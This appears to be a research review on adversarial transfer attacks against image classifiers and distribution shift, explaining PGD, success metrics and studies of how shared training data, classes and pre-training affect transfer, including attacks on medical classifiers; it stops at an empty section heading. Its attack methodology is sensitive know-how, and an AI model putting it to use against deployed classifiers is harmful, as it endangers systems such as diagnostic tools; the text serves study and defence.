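# Adversarial transferability and distribution shift in image classifiers

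## What are transfer attacks and distribution shift?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled example images. They go wrong in two ways that researchers have mostly studied separately. First, an attacker can change an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Second, a classifier can lose accuracy without an attack because the images it receives in use differ from the images it learned from. Such a difference between two sets of data is called a distribution shift.

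A transfer attack uses an adversarial example computed on one classifier to fool another that the attacker has never seen. These attacks often work, so keeping a model secret does not protect it. The attacker and defender seldom train on the same images, and they may not even use the same classes, so a realistic transfer attack takes place under distribution shift. Most experiments that measure transfer leave this shift out.

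### Losses and gradients

Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of numbers (one for each pixel in each colour channel), and let $y$ be its correct label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. The classifier $f$ turns $x$ into a probability for each class and outputs the most probable class. A loss function $L(f(x), y)$ gives larger values for worse answers. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that $f$ gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

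Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* that an attacker needs to change this procedure only slightly. The attacker holds the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the image, and changes the image so that the loss rises. This input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases, with the other values held fixed.

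A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. If every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss, the total increase is about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With 150,528 entries, shifts too small to see can together increase the loss substantially.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change an attack may make to an image. Most work applies it to each pixel value separately (the L∞ norm). With a budget of 16/255, each value may change by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

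### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. One step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. In order:

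1. Start at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid brightness range.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

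For example, a pixel might have a value of 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start moves it to 103 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The word "descent" is a little confusing because the method raises the loss, but this is the same as descending on the negative of the loss. An untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong label, runs as above. For a targeted attack, which seeks one chosen wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and lowers the loss.

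PGD could in principle get stuck on a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD is close to the best a gradient-based attacker can do against the model whose gradients it uses, but it isn't evidence about any other model. In the same paper, they also used PGD for a defence called adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training.

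### From surrogate to victim

In a transfer attack the attacker cannot compute the gradients of the model under attack, which is the victim. So the attacker trains or downloads a stand-in, the surrogate, runs PGD on that, and sends the resulting image to the victim unchanged. The attacker gets no trial runs and sees none of the victim's answers along the way. (Attacks that do query the victim and learn from its replies form a separate family.)

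The approximation above explains why attacks transfer. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the victim's loss by about the dot product of $\delta$ and the victim's input gradient. If that gradient points partly the same way as the surrogate's, a perturbation that raises one model's loss also raises the other's. Gradient similarity measures this agreement as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at the same image, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The approximation holds only near the original image, but it holds over a larger region for smoother models, whose gradients change less as the input changes.

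A transferred attack is usually weaker than a direct one, and sometimes much weaker. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD on the network's own gradients cut this to 50.0%. When the same attack used gradients from a separately trained copy that had also had adversarial training, accuracy was 64.2%, and when it used gradients from a copy with ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%.

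### Measuring success

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which for an untargeted attack is the share of perturbed images that the victim labels wrongly. Some papers instead report the accuracy that remains, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) does, or the drop in accuracy, as Richards and colleagues do, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on the same images after perturbation. These three measures can rank the same results differently, as the following example with two imaginary victims shows.

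| | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on perturbed images | 25% | 55% |
| Drop in accuracy | 35 points | 35 points |
| Share of correct answers lost | 58% | 39% |
| Wrong labels among all perturbed images | 75% | 45% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 35 points on both victims. But the share of initially correct answers that it turned wrong was 1.5 times as high for victim A. The 75% in the bottom row overstates the attack's effect, since victim A mislabelled 40% of the images before the attack. The drop in accuracy is also limited by the victim's clean accuracy, so a victim that starts at 30% cannot lose 35 points however good the attack is. This matters for any comparison across victims that differ in clean accuracy, as victims trained on different data or different classes often do.

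Researchers usually test only on images that every model in the experiment labels correctly beforehand. Without this filter, success rates can be hard to interpret because they may include errors the attack didn't cause. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked vision models on medical images and found almost no correlation between success and the size or visibility of the perturbation. They concluded that success rate alone is an inadequate measure, which is fair because it doesn't measure visibility. But their models had never trained on the medical labels, so many of the "successes" were probably errors the models would also have made on clean images. Such errors would not depend on the size of the perturbation.

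For two-class problems, such as "tumour" against "no tumour", some researchers report the drop in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. AUC can stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.8, two negatives score 0.4 and 0.3, and the classifier outputs "positive" above 0.5. An attack that halves every score preserves the ranking, so AUC stays at 1, but both positives fall below the threshold and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

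Targeted success counts only the images to which the victim gives the attacker's chosen label, and it is much harder to achieve than untargeted success. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks from one surrogate against three ordinarily trained victims, using only images that all the models had labelled correctly. The strongest attack's untargeted success averaged 71.9% at a budget of 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. Its targeted success averaged 11.7% at 16/255.

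Wang, Zheng and colleagues think the gap suggests that large budgets inflate untargeted success rates, because a large perturbation can make an image hard for any classifier to recognize without exploiting a weakness that the models share. Their figures only partly support this. Plain PGD from the same surrogate, at the same budget of 16/255, fooled the three victims only 6.2% of the time, so a perturbation of that size is not enough by itself to fool them reliably. A smaller budget also weakens every attack, including one that relies only on shared weaknesses. A safer conclusion is that a transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attack's budget and goal.

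### Current practice

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred attacks, and is the fullest guide to how researchers now test transfer. Its default surrogate is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (which builds up features from small local patches). The test set is 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The benchmark tests whether attacks transfer to other convolutional networks, vision transformers (which relate patches across the whole image) and five defended systems. Attacks can change each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its full range, and run for 10 steps if untargeted or 300 if targeted.

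Under these settings, a basic iterative attack, essentially PGD without the random start, fools the surrogate 99.6% of the time, the older convolutional network VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. The attack transfers poorly because it has overfitted to its surrogate. OPS, the strongest single-surrogate attack in the benchmark, averages gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image and fools the same transformer 90.6% of the time, but its targeted success rate on that model is only 13.0%.

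Many attacks score close to 40% against the adversarially trained victim, including the basic attack that has little effect on the transformer. Most of that figure probably comes from mistakes the victim already makes on clean images, as with victim A above.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that several newer attacks perform worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, under identical conditions, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. They recommend comparing attacks within the same family and reporting how much computation each attack requires. They also recommend saving perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing, because a real attacker has to send a file, and saving it rounds the pixel values.

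### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution $P(X, Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of image $X$ and label $Y$. A shift occurs whenever the training distribution differs from the one the model faces later. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) sorts shifts by their cause, and four kinds matter here.

Most authors use the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a classifier that learned to recognize chairs and bicycles from photographs may fail on paintings of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

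Class frequencies can change while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of pneumonia cases and clears 99% of healthy patients. Its accuracy falls from 98.6% to 87.3% if the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 1% to 30%, even though no individual X-ray is harder to read.

The set of labels can also change. In open-set label shift, which *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) treats formally, the test data include a class that was absent from the training data. An ordinary classifier misclassifies every example of that class because it can only predict classes it was trained on.

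Lastly, the link between features and labels can change. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water, a network can score well by recognising water, but it will then mislabel a waterbird standing in a wood. The bird still determines the correct label, but the background no longer predicts it. In concept shift, a more radical version, the labelling rule itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of "local news", which covers different articles depending on where the newspaper is.

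### Where shift enters a transfer attack

Distribution shift can arise between the surrogate's training data and the victim's, between clean images and perturbed ones, and between the victim's training data and the images it receives in deployment. These three shifts are easy to confuse, and a single attack can involve all of them. For example, an attacker might train a surrogate on their own photographs, then use it to perturb a picture taken at night and submit that picture to a victim trained on a company's daytime photographs.

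Perturbed images count as changed inputs because only their pixels change, and their correct labels stay the same. They are unusual because someone computed the change from a model's gradients, whereas a shift in deployment, such as nightfall, does not depend on a model or an adversary.

Data overlap is the share of training images that the surrogate and victim have in common, and class overlap is the share of output classes they have in common. Neither measures how similar the two training distributions are. Two models trained on random halves of one dataset have no data overlap, yet both halves follow the same distribution. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) uses pictures of cats and dogs collected separately through Google and Bing, so the classes match but the distributions may not. Missing classes can also prevent an attack from running. If the surrogate has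 no output for "ambulance", it has no loss for that label, so PGD in its ordinary form cannot start on a picture of an ambulance.

The usual benchmark trains the surrogate and victim models on the same dataset, typically ImageNet. Richards and colleagues, who ran early tests with partial data overlap and partial class overlap, call this an unrealistic advantage for the attacker, because companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data. Alecci and colleagues set out to test the commercial models of large technology firms but did not know what data to train a surrogate on. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) also treats a shared data distribution as the rare case.

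When a benchmark trains the attacker's and victim's models on the same dataset, its success rates describe an attacker who already has the victim's training set. Sharing the dataset makes comparisons between attacks fairer because it keeps the training data constant, and many real systems do start from the same public data.

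## Does sharing training images make attacks transfer better?

Richards and colleagues describe a common expectation that attacks transfer better the more closely the surrogate's training data match the victim's. Testing this requires changing the training images while keeping the classes fixed, which few studies have done. The results of those studies mostly support the expectation. But attacks also transfer between models that share no training images, and the architecture or starting weights can matter as much as the images.

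### Disjoint halves of MNIST

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, also contains the first test of whether sharing training images makes attacks transfer better. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, into two non-overlapping halves. They trained a small network and a larger one on the first half, and a second copy of the small network on the second half. All three were simple non-convolutional networks, and each mislabelled about 2% of clean test images.

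For each network, the researchers searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make that network mislabel it. The changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel (as a root mean square), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They transferred poorly to networks trained on the other half, which mislabelled between 5.1% and 8.2% of the changed images, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% of images with random noise of the same size. Sharing a training half did not reliably improve transfer. The larger network mislabelled 26.2% of the images made for the small network trained on the same half, but the small network mislabelled only 6.25% of the images made for the larger one.

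The smallest possible change is a poor test of transfer because it barely takes the image across the surrogate's decision boundary (the line where its predicted label changes). A victim whose boundary lies slightly further away will still label the image correctly. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the two networks trained on the same half of the data mislabelled 96% and 98% of each other's adversarial examples. Pairs trained on different halves mislabelled between 22% and 50%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

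The cleanest comparison in these results uses the larger network as the surrogate, because its two victims had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights and which half of the training images they were trained on. Attacks made with this surrogate fooled the victim trained on the same half as the surrogate 96% of the time and the other victim 22% of the time.

The attacks transfer even when the models share no images because both halves of MNIST follow the same distribution, so networks trained on either half learn much the same thing. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s. The classifiers learned similar weights. A linear classifier's weights determine which changes to an image will fool it, so the two had similar adversarial examples.

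One weakness of the MNIST experiment is that it used a single network for each condition. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings but different random starting weights. Their attacks differed noticeably in how well they transferred to 100 victims. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 96% against 22%, but it could explain small gaps between single surrogates.

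### Disjoint halves of three medical datasets

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested this much more fully in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They noted that earlier studies of transfer attacks on medical systems had all assumed the attacker had the victim model's training data, a strange assumption when that data is a hospital's private scans.

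They used three tasks:

- In ophthalmology, the networks decided whether a photograph of the retina showed diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral.
- In radiology, they looked for 14 kinds of disease in chest X-rays.
- In pathology, they looked for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, in small patches of microscope images.

For each task, the researchers randomly split the training data into two halves, d1 and d2. Each half contained about 39,000 retinal photographs, 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 patches, depending on the task. They split the data by patient so that near-identical pictures of one person could not end up in both halves. Because the split was random, the experiment measures the effect of data overlap without differences in how the attacker and the victim collected their images.

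The victim was always trained on d1, and the surrogates were trained on d1, d2 or a random half of d2. All the networks in this part of the study started from different random weights. The researchers used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and two attacks, PGD and its one-step version, FGSM. The perturbation budget was 0.02 on images scaled from -1 to 1, or about 2.5 of the usual 255 brightness steps. They chose the largest budget at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image.

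They also checked whether noise alone could explain the damage. They shuffled the pixel values of each adversarial perturbation into random positions and added the result to the image, which keeps the amount of change the same but destroys its pattern. At the chosen budget, the shuffled perturbations lowered AUC by at most 0.01, so nearly all of the damage came from the pattern. At three times the budget, shuffled FGSM perturbations lowered ophthalmology AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, so the control would matter in a study with larger perturbations.

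The table gives the victims' AUC, averaged over the two attacks and the two architectures. Lower values mean a stronger attack. An AUC below 0.5 means the victim tends to rank healthy images as more diseased than diseased ones.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Ophthalmology | Radiology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as victim's | d1 (all shared) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
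| Same as victim's | d2 (none shared) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as victim's | Half of d2 (none shared) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | d1 (all shared) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | d2 (none shared) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half of d2 (none shared) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the architectures matched, training the surrogate on d2 instead of d1 weakened the attack in every task. The attack kept about 70% of its effect on AUC in ophthalmology and radiology, and 43% in pathology. Bortsova and colleagues trained only one surrogate for each combination of architecture and training set, so the exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. But both attacks weakened against both victim architectures, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

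When the architectures differed, training data mattered much less in two of the tasks. Switching from d1 to d2 then raised the victim's AUC by only 0.01 in radiology and 0.03 in pathology, compared with 0.08 and 0.26 when the architectures matched. In ophthalmology, the increase was similar with different architectures (0.11) and with the same one (0.12). A plausible explanation is that a surrogate with the victim's architecture and data shares many of the victim's peculiarities, and that changing the architecture already removes most of them. The attacks that still transfer may depend on patterns that a model would learn from any large sample of the same images.

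The surrogates trained on half of d2 show that the number of images can matter separately from overlap. In ophthalmology, halving the surrogate's training set reduced the attack's effectiveness more (by 0.19 with the same architecture) than removing all the shared images did (by 0.12). The surrogate trained on fewer images had probably learned the task less well, and so approximated the victim less well. In pathology, the surrogate trained on half of d2 was slightly more effective than the one trained on all of it, perhaps because 74,000 patches were already enough.

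### Pre-training as hidden data overlap

Many medical classifiers are first trained on ImageNet, a step called pre-training, and then on medical images. Their developers either do the pre-training themselves or download a network that someone else has pre-trained. Two developers who keep their scans private may still have a large collection of training photographs in common, because both of their networks were pre-trained on ImageNet.

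Bortsova and colleagues tested every combination of pre-trained and randomly initialised networks. All of the surrogates and victims then learned from d1, so the medical images were the same throughout. These are the results for pairs with the same architecture:

| Victim's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Ophthalmology | Radiology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
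| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In ophthalmology, AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 when both networks were pre-trained, so the victim ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. General fragility in pre-trained victims doesn't explain this drop, because the same kind of victim kept an AUC of 0.80 when the surrogate had started from random weights, even though that surrogate had learned from exactly the same retinal photographs.

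In all three tasks, attacks transferred better when the surrogate matched the victim's starting weights, whether pre-trained or random. This held even in pathology, where attacks between two pre-trained networks were weaker than attacks between two randomly initialised ones. The pre-trained pathology victim scored 0.61 against a pre-trained surrogate and 0.71 against a random one, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The randomly initialised victim scored 0.41 against a random surrogate and 0.60 against a pre-trained one. How much attacks gained from both networks being pre-trained on ImageNet varied by task.

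Pre-training could make networks more alike in two ways. Pre-trained networks with the same architecture start from identical weights, and they may also keep some of what they learned from the photographs. Identical weights cannot be the whole explanation, because networks with different architectures cannot share them, yet pre-training still strengthened attacks between such networks in two of the three fields. These attacks lowered AUC to 0.24 in ophthalmology and 0.50 in radiology, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for randomly initialised networks. In pathology the effect was again reversed, with an AUC of 0.75 for pre-trained networks and 0.71 for randomly initialised ones.

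Bortsova and colleagues favour the idea that networks keep features from ImageNet. They point out that pre-training raised AUC on clean images by 0.08 in ophthalmology, 0.03 in radiology and not at all in pathology, and that transfer increased most where this gain was largest. The pattern is consistent with their idea, but it is a correlation across only three tasks. They also did not pre-train networks on separate halves of ImageNet, so it is hard to tell whether the shared photographs matter or whether any two networks first trained on photographs would become similarly alike.

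### Victims trained on few images

A hospital with private data may not have much of it, so Bortsova and colleagues trained another set of victim models on a tenth of d1, or about 4,000 images in ophthalmology and radiology and 15,000 in pathology. The surrogates were trained on all of d2, which was about ten times as large as the victims' training set and shared no medical images with it.

| Victim and surrogate | Attack | Ophthalmology | Radiology | Pathology |
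|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pre-trained | None | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Both pre-trained | Same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Both pre-trained | Different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Both random | None | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Both random | Same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Both random | Different architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The attacks had almost no effect on the randomly initialised victims. In ophthalmology this may be partly because the victim had learned so little that there was little to disrupt, but that can't explain the pathology result, where the victim reached 0.81 on clean images and lost only 0.03. A victim trained on all of d1 had lost 0.20 to the same kind of surrogate. Neither victim shared any images with its surrogate, so the amount of data the victim was trained on made a large difference even without overlap.

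The pre-trained ophthalmology victim had no such protection, and its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. This is probably the study's most important result for developers, because keeping the medical images private did little to protect the model when the attacker could download the same starting weights.

The pathology figures also complicate the researchers' explanation of pre-training. Pre-training slightly lowered the clean AUC of these small victim models, yet it made attacks more effective. That should not happen if transfer depends only on how much a network gains from pre-training.

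Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems consider customised architectures, random initialisation and private data, provided that performance doesn't suffer much. That condition excludes many cases. Without pre-training, the small ophthalmology victim's AUC on clean images was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a developer with 4,000 images who chose random initialisation for security would lose most of the classifier's usefulness.

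### Images from different sources

Random halves of one dataset are more alike than two datasets collected by different people. Alecci and colleagues addressed this with their DUMB framework, named after the three things it varies: dataset source, model architecture and class balance. They defined three two-class tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women) and collected 10,000 pictures for each task through Google and another 10,000 through Bing. For every task and source, they trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 72 models. They tested attacks made with each model on every model for the same task, and included simple image edits such as blurring for comparison, for a total of 12,960 tests.

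Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, even if their training images came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, attacks were close to useless on some tasks. The most effective attack was TIFGSM, which is designed for transfer. It fooled the victims trained to tell men from women almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions. Edits such as blurring or blacking out part of the image beat the gradient-based attacks in 79 to 101 of the 336 comparisons for each task, mostly when the architectures differed.

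Class balance also affected how well attacks transferred. When the victim model was trained on four pictures of women for every picture of a man, attacks easily made it mislabel men but rarely women. This may be because the model favors the more common class, so a small change to the image is enough to make it choose that class. Averaging the success rate over both classes would hide this difference.

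The evidence on dataset source is weaker than Alecci and colleagues suggest. They conclude that collecting separate surrogate data may make attacks less effective, but their analysis of this question compares attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the opposite direction. Because the sources differ in both cases, the comparison can show that one direction is easier, but not what the attacker loses by using a different source. For men and women, the Google-trained victims were easier to fool, possibly because they were also less accurate on clean pictures. Attacks in this study generally worked better on less accurate models.

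The two sources may also have been unusually similar. The researchers removed drawings, paintings and poor-quality pictures from both collections by hand. They describe removing duplicates within each collection but not between them, and two search engines can return the same picture. They fine-tuned pretrained networks, so models with the same architecture probably began from the same weights. The medical results suggest that shared starting weights alone could help attacks transfer, which might partly explain why architecture mattered more than source.

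The image changes were also large. The researchers let attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, almost five times the common limit of 16/255, with only a loose requirement that the picture stay similar to the original. Attacks this strong may succeed despite differences in training data that would stop a subtler attack.

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci et al., 2025) extended the same tests to 240 victim models per task, most of which had some form of adversarial training. The effect of using a different image source again depended on the task. When classifying men and women, adversarial training protected victims much less if the surrogate's training images came from the other search engine. The other two tasks showed little sign of this.

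In 20.5% of Marchiori and colleagues' evaluations, adversarial training made the victim easier to fool. Pairs with different sources made up half of the tests and accounted for 48.1% of these failures, which suggests that a difference in source was not an important cause. After allowing for the number of pairs of each kind, a difference in architecture raised the failure rate, and a difference in class balance added little to it. They stress that failures were most common when both architecture and class balance differed, but their design also included more pairs of that kind.

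### Recent experiments

In many experiments from 2025 and 2026, the attacker and the victim still share a dataset. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, draws surrogates and victims from a pool of 68 defended models, all for CIFAR-10.

The medical study by Curl and colleagues has limited relevance here. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on four medical datasets, with seven attacks and five budgets, in 3,500 configurations. But every model used its ImageNet weights unchanged, so the surrogates and victims shared all their training images, none of which were medical.

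Across perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, transferred attacks succeeded 75.5% to 79.0% of the time between convolutional networks and 91.4% to 92.8% of the time between transformers. These figures probably include many errors that the attacks did not cause. The best result was 92.3%, for an attack that combines several models' gradients, but the attacker also seems to have had the victim's own gradients. Curl and colleagues describe this attack as using all the surrogates in an architectural family, and the victims came from the same family. The study provides very little evidence about how attacks transfer between trained medical classifiers, and none about how much shared medical images help.

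The label "cross-dataset" can also mislead. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, the researchers trained all five detectors on one collection of real and faked faces, FaceForensics++. For the cross-dataset tests, they changed only the pictures under attack, taking them from another collection, Celeb-DF-V2. The tests therefore can't show what an attacker loses by training on different data. PGD's success rate against a different detector fell from 89.8% to 66.7%, but it also fell from 99.6% to 65.1% when the attacker computed the perturbation on the victim itself. No transfer takes place in that second case, so the fall must come from the change of pictures.

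Federated learning offers a more natural setting for testing partial overlap. Many participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data, so a dishonest client already holds some of the victim's training images. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) gave the attacker the data of a chosen number of clients and measured how well attacks transferred from a surrogate trained on it. Having the images helped, and transfer improved further when the attacker kept the clients' data separate and trained the surrogate in the same federated way as the victim. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, study transfer between the clients' own models and relate it to differences in the clients' data.

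Counting clients is still an imperfect way to measure overlap. Each additional client gives the surrogate more of the victim's images but also more images in total, and the ophthalmology results suggest that a larger training set would help the attacker even if the victim had not been trained on those images. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to keep the size of the surrogate's training set fixed and replace the victim's images with new ones a few at a time. Richards and colleagues varied the overlap in steps, but they changed the classes at the same time.

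## What happens when surrogate and victim share only some classes?

Two developers building animal classifiers may choose different animals, and an attacker usually has to guess which classes the victim knows. Richards and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer when the two models share only some classes and only some training images. More overlap did not reliably make attacks stronger. Success rose mainly with class overlap on two of their datasets and mainly with data overlap on the other two. Their perturbation budget was very large and their measure of success has problems, so the individual numbers are less reliable than the difference between the datasets.

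### Half the classes and half the data

In each trial, Richards and colleagues gave each model half of a dataset's classes and half of the data. They varied how many classes and how many images the two models had in common. The training sets stayed the same size, which matters because a smaller training set can by itself weaken a surrogate's attacks, as it did with the retinal photographs.

In CIFAR-10, for example, each model learns five of the ten classes. The surrogate might learn cat, dog, deer, ship and truck, while the victim learns cat, dog, frog, horse and airplane. They share two of their five classes, a class overlap of 40%. The two models may have learned cats and dogs from the same pictures, different pictures or partly overlapping sets.

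Class overlap and data overlap are not fully independent. Models can only share images of classes that both of them learn, so the two models in this example have at most 40% of their training images in common. A setting can combine 40% class overlap with 100% data overlap only if data overlap is measured within the shared classes. But then raising class overlap also raises the total number of shared images, even if data overlap stays at 100%.

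The experiments used four datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Mini-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet, also with 100 classes). The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps and an L∞ budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-100 experiments covered 25 combinations of class and data overlap, each run five times.

They measured success as the drop in the victim's accuracy on the shared classes. They had to leave out the other classes because a victim that never learned "ship" misclassifies every ship even without an attack. The measure is meaningless when the models share no classes. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) designed a separate attack for that case in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*.

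### Results on the four datasets

The table gives the correlation between attack success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 means success rises in a straight line with overlap, -1 means it falls in a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The image counts are for the full datasets, before the researchers divided them.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class | Correlation with class overlap | Correlation with data overlap |
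|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 6,000 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.66 | -0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | -0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 600 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Only four of the eight correlations are clearly positive, whereas all eight would be if attacks simply worked better between more similar models. Class overlap accounts for about 67% of the variance in attack success on Fashion-MNIST (the square of the correlation, 0.82) but only about 5% on Mini-ImageNet. Data overlap accounts for about 10% on Fashion-MNIST and about 67% on Mini-ImageNet.

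The smaller correlations may be noise. With 25 combinations, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.40 in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. If the researchers calculated every correlation over 25 combinations, then 0.32, -0.31 and 0.22 are all compatible with no relation, and -0.43 is barely past the threshold. CIFAR-10 would then be the only dataset with some evidence that more overlap weakened attacks. The four large correlations are much harder to attribute to chance.

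Class overlap had the larger correlation on both ten-class datasets, and data overlap had the larger one on both hundred-class datasets. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but such a pattern has at least two plausible explanations.

One reason has to do with how PGD chooses its direction. Let $z_j$ be the surrogate's raw score for class $j$, $p_j$ the probability it gives to that class, and $y$ the correct class. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

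$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

The attack pushes the image away from its correct class and towards each wrong class in proportion to the probability the surrogate currently gives that class. If the surrogate classifies a picture of a cat and gives "dog" most of the probability left over for wrong classes, most of the push towards wrong classes goes towards "dog". The attack can still work on a victim with no "dog" class, either by removing the features that made the picture look like a cat or because another of the victim's classes looks like a dog, but part of the perturbation may have little effect.

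This problem should matter less with more classes. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 families of five, such as five kinds of flower. If a victim learns a random 50 of the 100 classes, including roses, it has about a 94% chance of also learning at least one of the other four flowers. A CIFAR-10 victim that learns cats and four random other classes has only a 44% chance of also learning dogs. So with 100 classes, the victim will usually have a similar class for the attack to push towards, even if the surrogate learned a different one.

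The other reason is the number of images per class. A model trained on a few hundred images of each class probably depends more on the details of those particular images, so it matters more whether the surrogate was trained on the same ones. With thousands of images per class, models learn much the same thing from two separate samples. The medical results are consistent with this: adversarial examples from surrogates that shared no medical images with the victim barely affected randomly initialised victims trained on small datasets.

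Because the datasets with more classes also have fewer images per class, this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. If class overlap still mattered most when the experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class, the number of classes would be the better explanation. Measuring gradient similarity in every setting would also help. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that gradient similarity and smoothness both correlated with attack success much more closely than the surrogate's accuracy did. If class mismatch weakens attacks by changing their direction, gradient similarity should fall too.

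### More variation with fewer shared classes

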